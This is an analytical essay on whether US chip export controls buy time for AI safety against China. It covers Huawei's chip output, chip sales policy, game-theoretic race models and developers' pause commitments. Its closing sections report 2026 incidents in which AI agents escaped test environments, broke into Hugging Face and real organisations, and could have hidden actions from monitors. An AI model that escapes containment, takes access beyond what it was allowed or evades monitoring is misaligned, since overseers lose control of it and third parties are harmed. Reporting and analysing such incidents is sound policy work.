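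Soha also reports that the latest Zhipu model in the survey carried traces of Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. This makes a complete switch to Chinese chips at Zhipu less likely, but starting a model on Nvidia chips does not rule out training it on Huawei's. Zhipu's timetable may be better evidence. Reuters reported on 26 November that its next flagship, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule, and one source told the agency that the new American restrictions could push the release into 2027. Losing access to foreign data centres would have mattered little to a company that could train its best models wholly on Chinese chips.

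Each claim could be true of different models. Chinese developers may be able to train a good model on domestic chips and still prefer American ones for their largest runs. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on Nvidia chips abroad, while others mix Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Chan said the real benchmark would be how well models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips. Until independent testers have such models, the small lag is not good evidence that China can do without American hardware.

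### Serving the users

The shortage of compute is easiest to see after a model succeeds. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its API after it released R1 in January 2025, and AI Frontiers infers that it could not meet demand. In 2026, demand for Kimi K3 brought Moonshot close to the limit of its servers, and it stopped taking new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Zhipu's reported delay with GLM-5.5 suggests that it was short of compute for training.

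In January 2025, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, predicted in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that the controls might have their effect on serving, which means running models for users. Newer models work through a problem at length before they answer. If a reply that once took a second now takes ten, the same chips can handle only a tenth as many requests. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, need even more computing power.

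However, China is better placed to run models than its share of H100-equivalents suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before the American ban. These count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, but the H20 has fast memory and is arguably better than an H100 at running models. One of the American rules therefore left China with a large stock of chips suited to this work, for which it is now short of computing power.

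Serving capacity matters for global risk because it determines how many copies of a model a Chinese company or the Chinese state can run at once, for example to search for weaknesses in foreign networks or to do AI research. A shortage of capacity does less to limit misuse by other people, because anyone with suitable chips can run Kimi K3. A criminal in Europe could rent chips from an American company instead of waiting for Moonshot to add servers.

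### What would have happened without the controls

A lag of half a year is not enough to judge whether the controls worked. Without them, China might have drawn level or gone ahead. But Chinese developers also have less money and fewer paying customers, so they might have trailed by half a year even with unrestricted access to chips.

Spending gives a rough idea of how much the controls add to China's lag. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. If both could buy the same chips at the same prices, China's deficit would be about 7.5-fold instead of 16-fold. By the formula above, that would shorten the lag from 12.3 months to 8.9 with threefold yearly gains in efficiency, or from 5.8 to 4.2 with 60-fold gains, so the controls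 would account for roughly two to three months. Chinese companies might have spent more if they had been free to buy. If they had spent twice as much, the controls would account for about three to six months. These figures depend on crude assumptions, but the controls seem unlikely to account for a year or more of today's lag.

The restrictions on chipmaking tools may matter more than those on chips. AI Frontiers argues that without American pressure on the Dutch, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably many more, and could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. China might then have had plenty of its own chips by now. Nobody can check this, because it depends on how well SMIC would have used the machines and how much Beijing would have invested.

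The controls may also take longer to work than their critics assume. Heim pointed out in January 2025 that the first rules had let Nvidia sell nearly unrestricted chips for a year, and that developers with old stocks could still train models that needed about 20,000 chips. He expected a shortage to matter more once training took hundreds of thousands or millions of chips. Almost two years later, China's lag was still close to its average since 2023. Anthropic blames evasion and distillation for this, and the 12 to 24 month lead it hopes for assumes that both end. The Institute for Progress calculated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Both figures assume much stricter controls than the United States has had.

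The November rule may be a better test, because it changed one source of chips on a known date. ChinaTalk's model suggests that by the end of 2028, the growth of China's frontier compute would be delayed by a little over a month for every tenth of its rented compute that the rule stops. The rule would therefore have to stop around half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. ChinaTalk expects the delay in capability to be smaller than the delay in compute. The rule exempts compute used only to recommend content, and the company that runs the two largest sites in Johor gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A generous reading of the exemption could leave much of the capacity at those sites in use.

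Lin reports an estimate from a person familiar with Moonshot's operations that the company's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. Chan also expects the gap to widen in the near term. If it does, researchers will still have trouble measuring the chip rule's effect, because American companies began to block distillation in the same months.

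## Delay now against an independent Chinese chip industry later

Some critics accept that the controls slow China for now but think the delay does not justify the long-term consequences. In their view, the United States gains a few months' lead, which will shrink, while pushing China to build a chip industry that the United States can never cut off. Washington could then no longer restrict Chinese compute in an emergency or ask for safety measures in return for chips. The delay could still be worthwhile if dangerous AI arrives before that industry is ready, so it matters how far along the industry is.

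### What Huawei made in 2026

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship that many. Epoch based its estimate on how many chips Huawei could supply with memory from each available source.

| Chip | Source of its memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
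|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 750,000 figure is a reported production target rather than a count, and Epoch calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. If the table is roughly right, only about one in six of Huawei's 2026 chips contains Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the foreign stockpile will run out this year. The 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's.

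Huawei delivered 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to the market research firm IDC. Mediafax's *SUA au încercat să oprească avansul tehnologic al Chinei* relays these figures from Reuters. To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to deliver more than 900,000 in the second half.

Earlier forecasts were far too low. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Three months later Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, rejected that number in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and forecast 805,000. Epoch's later estimate of 800,000 supports their forecast, although Epoch relies on SemiAnalysis for some of its data. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as Huawei's production. SemiAnalysis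 included chips built from more than 2.9 million pieces of silicon that Huawei had obtained from TSMC in breach of the controls. Kessler might have left those out if he was estimating the capacity of Chinese factories.

SemiAnalysis then made a similar mistake about 2026. It expected Huawei's output to fall because the foreign stockpile would be gone and Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. It was nearly right about Chinese HBM, but the stockpile lasted longer than it expected, and Huawei designed the 950PR to work with slower memory, which SemiAnalysis had dismissed as unsuitable for running leading models at scale. Both forecasts underestimated how well Huawei could get around a shortage, which is a reason to be careful with forecasts for 2028 or 2030.

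### Memory, yields and speed

The memory shortage is still severe. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet mass-producing HBM. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory may therefore be too high, or some of that memory may not be Chinese.

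Huawei's 950DT chip also provides less computing power per dollar than Nvidia's B300. Epoch estimated the B300's advantage at 3.4 times, assuming that a 950DT cost $20,000. But China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) in September, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. At that price, the B300 provides more than six times as much computing power per dollar.

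SMIC makes the processors themselves on a process called N+3, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC also gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The article cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product. TSMC needs about three months for similar processes.

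Manufacturing defects reduce the yield of large chips most. If defects are scattered at random, the yield, or share of good dies (the separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In Epoch's example, a process that yields 70% on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would yield only 12% on an 800-square-millimetre die. By the same formula, it would yield 18% on the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies and 35% on the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. The 70% is only an assumption, but the example shows why Huawei made its newer dies smaller even though a smaller die can do less work.

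On 8-bit numbers, Huawei's 950DT is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. On 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use to run models, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had put the gap between the best American and Huawei chips at about five times and forecast that it would reach 17 times by 2027. Epoch forecasts 17.5 times for that year. The two forecasts agree partly because both compare the companies' published plans. Tom's Hardware ranks Huawei's 950PR much higher, between the H100 and the H200, but that ranking makes sense only if one compares Huawei's 4-bit speed with Nvidia's 8-bit speed.

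Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system will join 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei's larger system can't, so its performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well the system performs.

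### What China could make by 2030

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia through 2030 in both chip speed and total compute production. Without EUV machines, SMIC probably can't make chips much denser this decade, and Chinese replacements for those machines are unlikely before 2030. Huawei therefore plans to stack layers of circuitry, first in phone chips and then in its Ascend AI chips in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser layers in 2028.

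Chinese memory production should grow quickly. Epoch estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could make the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2028, while it expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of nearly 100 million that year. Under a deliberately optimistic assumption about Chinese memory factories, Epoch's estimate for Huawei in 2030 is 12 to 18 million. Nvidia would probably still be far ahead, since that range is well below its expected output for 2028.

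But 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in a single year would be four to six times all the compute that ChinaTalk estimated China had in April 2026. Military competition may depend on how much more compute the United States has, while the risk of an accident or misuse may depend more on whether China has enough to build a dangerous system at all. In early 2025, Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips. China could perhaps make that many itself by about 2030, while still far behind Nvidia.

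### Who supplies the Chinese market

Estimates of Nvidia's share of Chinese sales in 2026 range from zero to about a third. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put it at zero in a podcast interview. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips delivered in China from January to June, a 34% share that made Nvidia the largest supplier, ahead of Huawei with 28%. IDC did not specify which models it counted, so its total may include weaker chips that Huang ignored. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Huawei's Eric Xu claims Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China but admits that Nvidia's share is hard to measure.

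Forecasters agree more about the direction of change. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of that market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Chinese chip companies would have 56%, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would make up the other 23%. Analysts at Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024 and thought it could fall to 8% in the coming years.

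Chinese companies can hold a large share of the market without China being self-sufficient. A 910C counts as a Chinese product in these statistics even if TSMC made its processor and Samsung its memory. Chinese companies could also reach a 90% share while buyers still get far fewer chips than they want.

### Would China have done this anyway?

China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014. A year later, its Made in China 2025 plan called for the country to make 70% of its core components and materials by 2025. SMIC was already producing a 7-nanometre chip by mid-2022, before the October controls. The fund's third round, which began in 2024, put $2 billion into CXMT, China's largest memory maker. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* agrees with RAND's Gerard DiPippo that Chinese governments will keep supporting such industries even if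 the economy is weak.

The controls changed the behaviour of Chinese chip buyers more than that of the Chinese government. The government had funded chip factories for years while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent kept buying from Nvidia, but all three now order from Huawei. ServerNews reports that the American ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 alarmed the Chinese government, which then began pushing companies towards domestic chips. Xu concedes that Chinese chips are slower but says buyers can be sure of getting them.

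Huawei also went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to buying $7.3 billion worth in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer, according to SemiAnalysis. The timing fits the October 2022 controls, but Huawei would have needed factories anyway, because separate American rules had already cut it off from TSMC in 2020. The controls probably brought Chinese independence forward by some years, but they weren't the only cause, and nobody has a good way to estimate how many years they added.

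### Controls on chips and controls on tools

Chip bans send Huawei more customers, while bans on chipmaking tools and HBM limit how much it can sell them. Which effect is stronger depends on whether Huawei is short of orders or parts, and in 2026 it is clearly short of parts. Xu admits Huawei can't meet demand even inside China. While that lasts, more customers mostly raise the price of Ascend chips and do little to increase production.

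SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could have produced more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the processors that China's most advanced factories could make. That is over three times what Epoch estimates Huawei will actually make. SemiAnalysis strongly supports the controls, and its earlier forecasts show how uncertain such figures are, but the memory shortage would have a large effect even if the estimate were off by half. China's negotiators also seem to see memory as the bottleneck. In trade talks in 2025, they asked the United States to relax its limits on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

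The extra customers may matter more later, because their money and bug reports help Huawei improve. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. In April 2026 its V4 model ran on Ascends from the day of its release. Running a model is much easier than training one, but Huawei had clearly improved. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that for at least a few years, Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. If they could buy as many Western chips as they wanted, Huawei would improve more slowly.

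The controls on memory and tools have gaps too. The United States announced its HBM rule on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. That month Samsung shipped seven million stacks of HBM to China, more than half of the 13 million that Patel and colleagues count in total. When the United States restricts a new kind of tool, Japan and the Netherlands often follow about six months later or not at all, and Chinese factories stock up in the meantime. Huawei has also planned around the rules. The machines that bond one layer of circuitry to another are mostly not controlled, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of them, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of that year. Tighter rules on memory and bonding tools would slow Chinese production without giving Huawei any extra customers, though Beijing might retaliate.

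### What the two sides conclude about the H20 and H200

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues for selling China good chips but not the best, because a shortage would make China invest more in its own. It adds that Huawei already sells phones and other devices in much of the world, so foreign customers might buy everything from Huawei if its AI chips became nearly as good as American ones. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Kessler made a similar argument for the H200 in January 2026, predicting that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

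Opponents of chip sales to China focus on how much compute it would gain. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the United States should ban the H20 because it is good at running models during training, which was taking up more and more of developers' compute. An H200 matches an H100 in peak speed, so the nearly 900,000 chips that Washington had approved by May 2026 would have given China at least as much computing power as all the Ascends that Epoch expects Huawei to make this year. The Council on Foreign Relations examined a scenario in which three million H200s are sold in 2026. According to TrendForce, the Council warned that exporting the chip would help Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones.

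Opponents of selling chips to China have the stronger argument for the next few years. A sale adds to China's compute immediately, and it doesn't reduce Huawei's sales, because Huawei would sell every chip it could make anyway. The case for sales gets stronger once Huawei has enough memory, because Nvidia would then be taking orders that Huawei could fill. But selling chips to keep China dependent works only if China agrees to stay dependent, and it has not agreed. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Beijing can refuse imports to protect Huawei's market even if Washington allows the sales.

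On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and its other licensed chips of that generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company gave no reason. Because the shipments stopped, nobody has really tested whether large sales would slow Chinese investment.

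### How soon dangerous AI arrives

Amodei answers this objection by arguing that China will catch up in chips only after the critical period, which he expected to come by 2030. Epoch's forecast that Huawei will trail through 2030 fits this well. But if the critical period came five years later than he expected, it could arrive just as China's memory factories, stacked chips and perhaps its own EUV machines were ready.

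Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued in February that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental tasks, was probably not close. The commentary starts from an argument by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman that the right policy on chips depends largely on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or about to level off. If superintelligence is close and needs the best chips, strict controls make sense, because a few years' delay could give the United States a permanent advantage. Brookings argued that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall", that leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that Zhipu's GLM-5 could write code about as well as American models after training entirely on Chinese chips. If superintelligence is not close, strict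 controls would mostly cost American companies their sales in China.

The argument holds if its premise is true, but later events count against the premise. By the summer of 2026, the strongest closed models could, in most attempts, break all the way through the simulated company network described earlier, and the US government had been worried enough about Anthropic's new models to cut off foreign users. By September, Amodei had written that AI was starting to speed up the development of its own successors, although he has an interest in people believing that. The claim about GLM-5 is also doubtful, because DePue found traces of Nvidia chips in a later Zhipu model.

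This evidence makes it hard to maintain that AI had stopped improving in early 2026, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is near. An AI system does not have to be superintelligent to help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, so a person worried about catastrophe should expect the critical period to begin earlier than Brookings does.

### An illustration

The table below shows how the best policy can depend on timing. The numbers are invented, although the first row starts from a Chinese lag of seven months, three of them due to the controls. With all the controls, China stays well behind until about 2030 and then nearly catches up using its own chips. With no controls, it keeps buying American chips and stays four months behind. Under a third policy, the United States sells chips but withholds chipmaking tools and HBM, so China's own industry stays weak.

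| Year dangerous AI arrives | Lag with all controls (months) | Lag with tool and HBM controls only | Lag with no controls | Chance, early forecast | Chance, late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 35% | 5% |
| 2029 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 35% | 10% |
| 2031 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15% | 15% |
| 2033 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 10% | 30% |
| 2035 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5% | 40% |
| **Average, early forecast** | **6.9** | **4.7** | **4.0** | | |
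| **Average, late forecast** | **3.5** | **5.0** | **4.0** | | |

Each average weights the lag in a given year by the chance that dangerous AI arrives that year. If the early forecast is right, the best choice is all the controls, which give an average lag of almost seven months. Under the late forecast, the third policy is best, and having no controls is better than having all of them. The third policy would work only if Beijing allowed imports of the chips.

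The reversal also depends on China not becoming independent without the controls. If it would have built its industry anyway, so that its lag with no controls also fell to three months in 2033 and one month in 2035, the average lag with no controls would be 2.5 months under the late forecast. All the controls would then be better than none, whichever forecast one believed. Critics who rely on this argument therefore have to show both that dangerous AI is a long way off and that the controls caused a good part of China's progress. The history since 2014 makes the second difficult to show.

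The average lead may also be the wrong measure, because it counts every month as equally useful. In Amodei's example, American developers pause for six months and stay ahead. In the table, the lead is longer than six months only with all the controls, and only in 2027 and 2029. With all the controls, the chance of having enough time for that pause is 70% under the early forecast and 15% under the late one. With either of the other two policies, it is zero. Someone who expected dangerous AI in the 2030s but thought a lead of six months or less was useless would still choose all the controls.

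## Would a lead be spent on safety?

In Amodei's example, American developers with a two-year lead use six months of it to make their systems safe. They would have to hold back voluntarily, and the plan works better if they are already more careful than their Chinese competitors. Researchers have used game theory to study when a developer has enough of a lead to be careful. In 2026, American companies paused parts of their training, which is some evidence about whether they would hold back.

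### How a gap changes the leader's choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, at building AI and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

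The teams may also care who wins. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and call the gap between the best team and the second-best Δ. In equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing its own choice, the best team wins and its safety is:

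s(top) = Δ/e if Δ/e < 1, and 1 otherwise.

The formula comes from the second team's incentive to cut safety. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), because the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and the second team then gets 1 − e. Winning is worth more whenever s is above Δ/e, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

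With an enmity of 0.8 and a narrow gap of 0.1, if the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing a safety just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.1 if it lost. It would therefore lower its safety, and the leader would respond by lowering its own, ending up at 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, with an 87.5% chance of disaster. With a wide gap of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. Once the gap reaches 0.8, the leader takes every precaution, and widening the gap makes no difference.

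This model is the best theoretical support for buying time. The leader doesn't need to be especially virtuous, since a wide gap removes the reason to cut corners. The percentages mean little, because the model assumes that the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

But the formula divides the gap by enmity, and critics think the controls raise both. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of raising both.

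| Effect of the controls | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Gap doubles, enmity unchanged | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Gap doubles, enmity rises by half | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Both double | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Gap rises by half, enmity doubles | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 62% |

In this model, the controls make the leader safer only if they increase the gap by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. If they have lengthened China's lag from four months to seven, as the rough estimate earlier suggested, the gap has grown by 75%, and the controls would do harm only if they had raised enmity by more than that. Nobody knows how to measure enmity that precisely, but the controls alone seem unlikely to have raised it so much.

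Armstrong and colleagues also find that more competitors usually make the race more dangerous, which supports keeping some developers out. In their model, the average chance of disaster is 83% with two teams and 92% with five if capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 0.5, enmity is 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities. But removing a team helps only if it would otherwise have come first or second, because the leader responds only to the team in second place.

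Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. In the same example with two teams, the chance of disaster is 83% when they know everyone's capability and 75% when they know no one's, not even their own. A team that can see a rival just behind it cuts its precautions sharply. AI developers can look up their rivals' scores on public rankings within days of a release, but they know much less about rivals' unreleased models.

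### When the country behind is the danger

In that model the second team is tempted to gamble but never does, because the leader lowers its own safety first. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a working paper that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call preliminary, the country behind can take the gamble. They want to understand how policies such as the American chip restrictions of 2022 and China's spending on its own chips affect global security.

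Two countries compete for a decisive advantage from a new technology. In each period a country can wait and learn more, use the most capable version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both countries. Losing lowers a country's payoff by e, which again stands for enmity, and a disaster lowers it by 1. A country that fully masters the technology can use it without risk, so both have a reason to wait.

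A simplified version with one round shows when the country behind gambles on using its best system instead of waiting. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits, and the system has a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Let e be how bad losing is for that country, on a scale where a disaster is 1. The expected harm from waiting is e. The expected harm from using the system is 0.1 for the risk of disaster plus 0.6e for the remaining chance of losing, so the country gambles if e is above 0.25. If it is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 5%, with the same risk of disaster, it gambles only if e is above about 0.67.

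*Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore concludes that the effect of a lead on safety depends on the kind of rivalry. If enmity is moderate, or the country behind has little chance of winning, that country holds back unless it catches up, so a gap is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the country behind is fairly capable, it cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Helping a hopeless competitor can raise the risk, and so can setting an equal competitor back enough to frustrate it but not enough to make it give up.

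China is probably closer to frustrated than hopeless. Its best models are about seven months behind, and its developers have good engineers and a growing supply of chips. The 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for might put China far enough behind to discourage it from racing. So if enmity is high, loosely enforced controls could be worse than either strict controls or none. But there is no public evidence that China has rushed an untested AI system into use for a decisive advantage over the United States, so this danger is hypothetical for now. Stafford and colleagues caution against reading their results as advice to widen or narrow gaps. They think that reducing enmity, or giving both countries reasons not to deploy, may work better.

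They also find that safety research can backfire if it stops too early. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, neither country uses its most capable version before mastering it if the risk of disaster from doing so is above about 20%. If researchers reduce that risk to just below 17%, both countries use that version at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. A few months of extra safety work could have this effect if it made a dangerous system look acceptable without making it safe. Larger improvements lower the overall risk, and the problem is smaller when enmity is high, because the countries would have used the risky version anyway.

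### What the models leave out

The most important omission is competition inside the leading country. Stafford and colleagues treat each country as a single player. Armstrong and colleagues allow any number of teams but assume the same enmity between all of them, even though an American company presumably minds losing to another American company less than the US government minds losing to China.

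The formula also works with more than one rival. Each rival will overtake the leader if the leader's safety is above that rival's Δ/e, so the leader's safety can be no higher than the smallest Δ/e. Suppose the Chinese rival is 0.35 behind with an enmity of 0.7, and an American rival is 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.2. The Chinese rival limits the leader's safety to 0.5, but the American one limits it to 0.25. Controls that pushed the Chinese rival back to 0.6 behind would raise the first limit to 0.86 and leave the leader's safety at 0.25.

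If Congress made all American companies take the same precautions, the domestic limit would disappear. The leader's safety would then be 0.5 without the controls and 0.86 with them. On these invented numbers, the controls raise safety only if the government also regulates its own companies. Amodei argues something similar when he says that one law can bind all the American developers.

The models also leave out copying. Because Chinese developers rely on American releases, an American delay would shrink the gap by less than the length of the delay. Neither model includes open-weight releases. In the older one, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a second developer that builds the same dangerous system a year later adds no risk. The teams in that model also don't learn how to make AI safer, and only decide how much of their existing safety knowledge to use.

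### How long anyone leads

The lead among American developers is small and changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, using the capabilities index described earlier. GPT-4 led the index for about a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months, the second-longest period.

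All of these models were American, according to Epoch AI. The count is of models rather than companies, so some changes may be a company overtaking its own model. Even so, seven weeks is less than a quarter of China's average lag. A company that stopped for six months on its own would probably stay ahead of every Chinese developer for most of that time but fall behind its American competitors within two or three months.

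The United States may therefore have a lead large enough to use for safety while no American company has one. This fits Amodei's complaint at Davos that developers could not slow down, though he blamed foreign adversaries.

### What Anthropic promised to do with a lead

Anthropic has been more explicit than most developers about when it would pause. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy listed capability levels and the protections each would require. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level.

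Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." The commitment was perhaps weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy if other developers did not adopt similar commitments.

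In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay, but only if it has a lead. The promise applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Such a model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that helps to double the pace of AI progress. Under those conditions, Anthropic would delay development and deployment until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

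This is almost exactly the behaviour that the buy-time case needs, except that the policy does not distinguish between American and Chinese competitors. Anthropic would need clear evidence of a lead over OpenAI and Google as well as DeepSeek and Moonshot. American models overtake each other every few weeks, so it would rarely have such evidence, however well the chip controls worked.

The controls matter more to a second promise in the same policy. If all the competitors that have or will soon have highly capable models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risks, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own work until it does. One careless competitor near the frontier would release Anthropic from this promise. The promise would apply if the controls kept careless Chinese developers away from the frontier and the American developers were all careful,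 but the controls couldn't make the American developers careful.

In the policy's introduction, Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", which means the company weakened its promise in anticipation of a problem. Anthropic also says it may pause in cases that neither promise covers, and within a few months it did.

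### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during tests its staff had set up wrongly.

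Both companies paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources towards safety. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

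OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave those environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted the network and resumed training on 1 October.

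The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found more problems, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

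These pauses show that American developers will sometimes stop. OpenAI gave up training time in a market where the lead changes every few weeks, apparently without a law requiring it. But its two pauses lasted about 25 days in total and covered only part of its work, and it spent the second mostly on securing its computers. Amodei's example requires a pause about seven times that long, with enough time to find out whether the models themselves have safe goals.

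### Whether the lead over China made a difference

OpenAI's published reasons for the September pause were about containment. It said it resumed because it had tested its defences, fixed the flaws and improved its ability to monitor and shut down its systems. The press accounts do not report that OpenAI cited its position relative to China when it stopped or restarted. Anthropic's promises depend on competitors in general, not on Chinese ones in particular.

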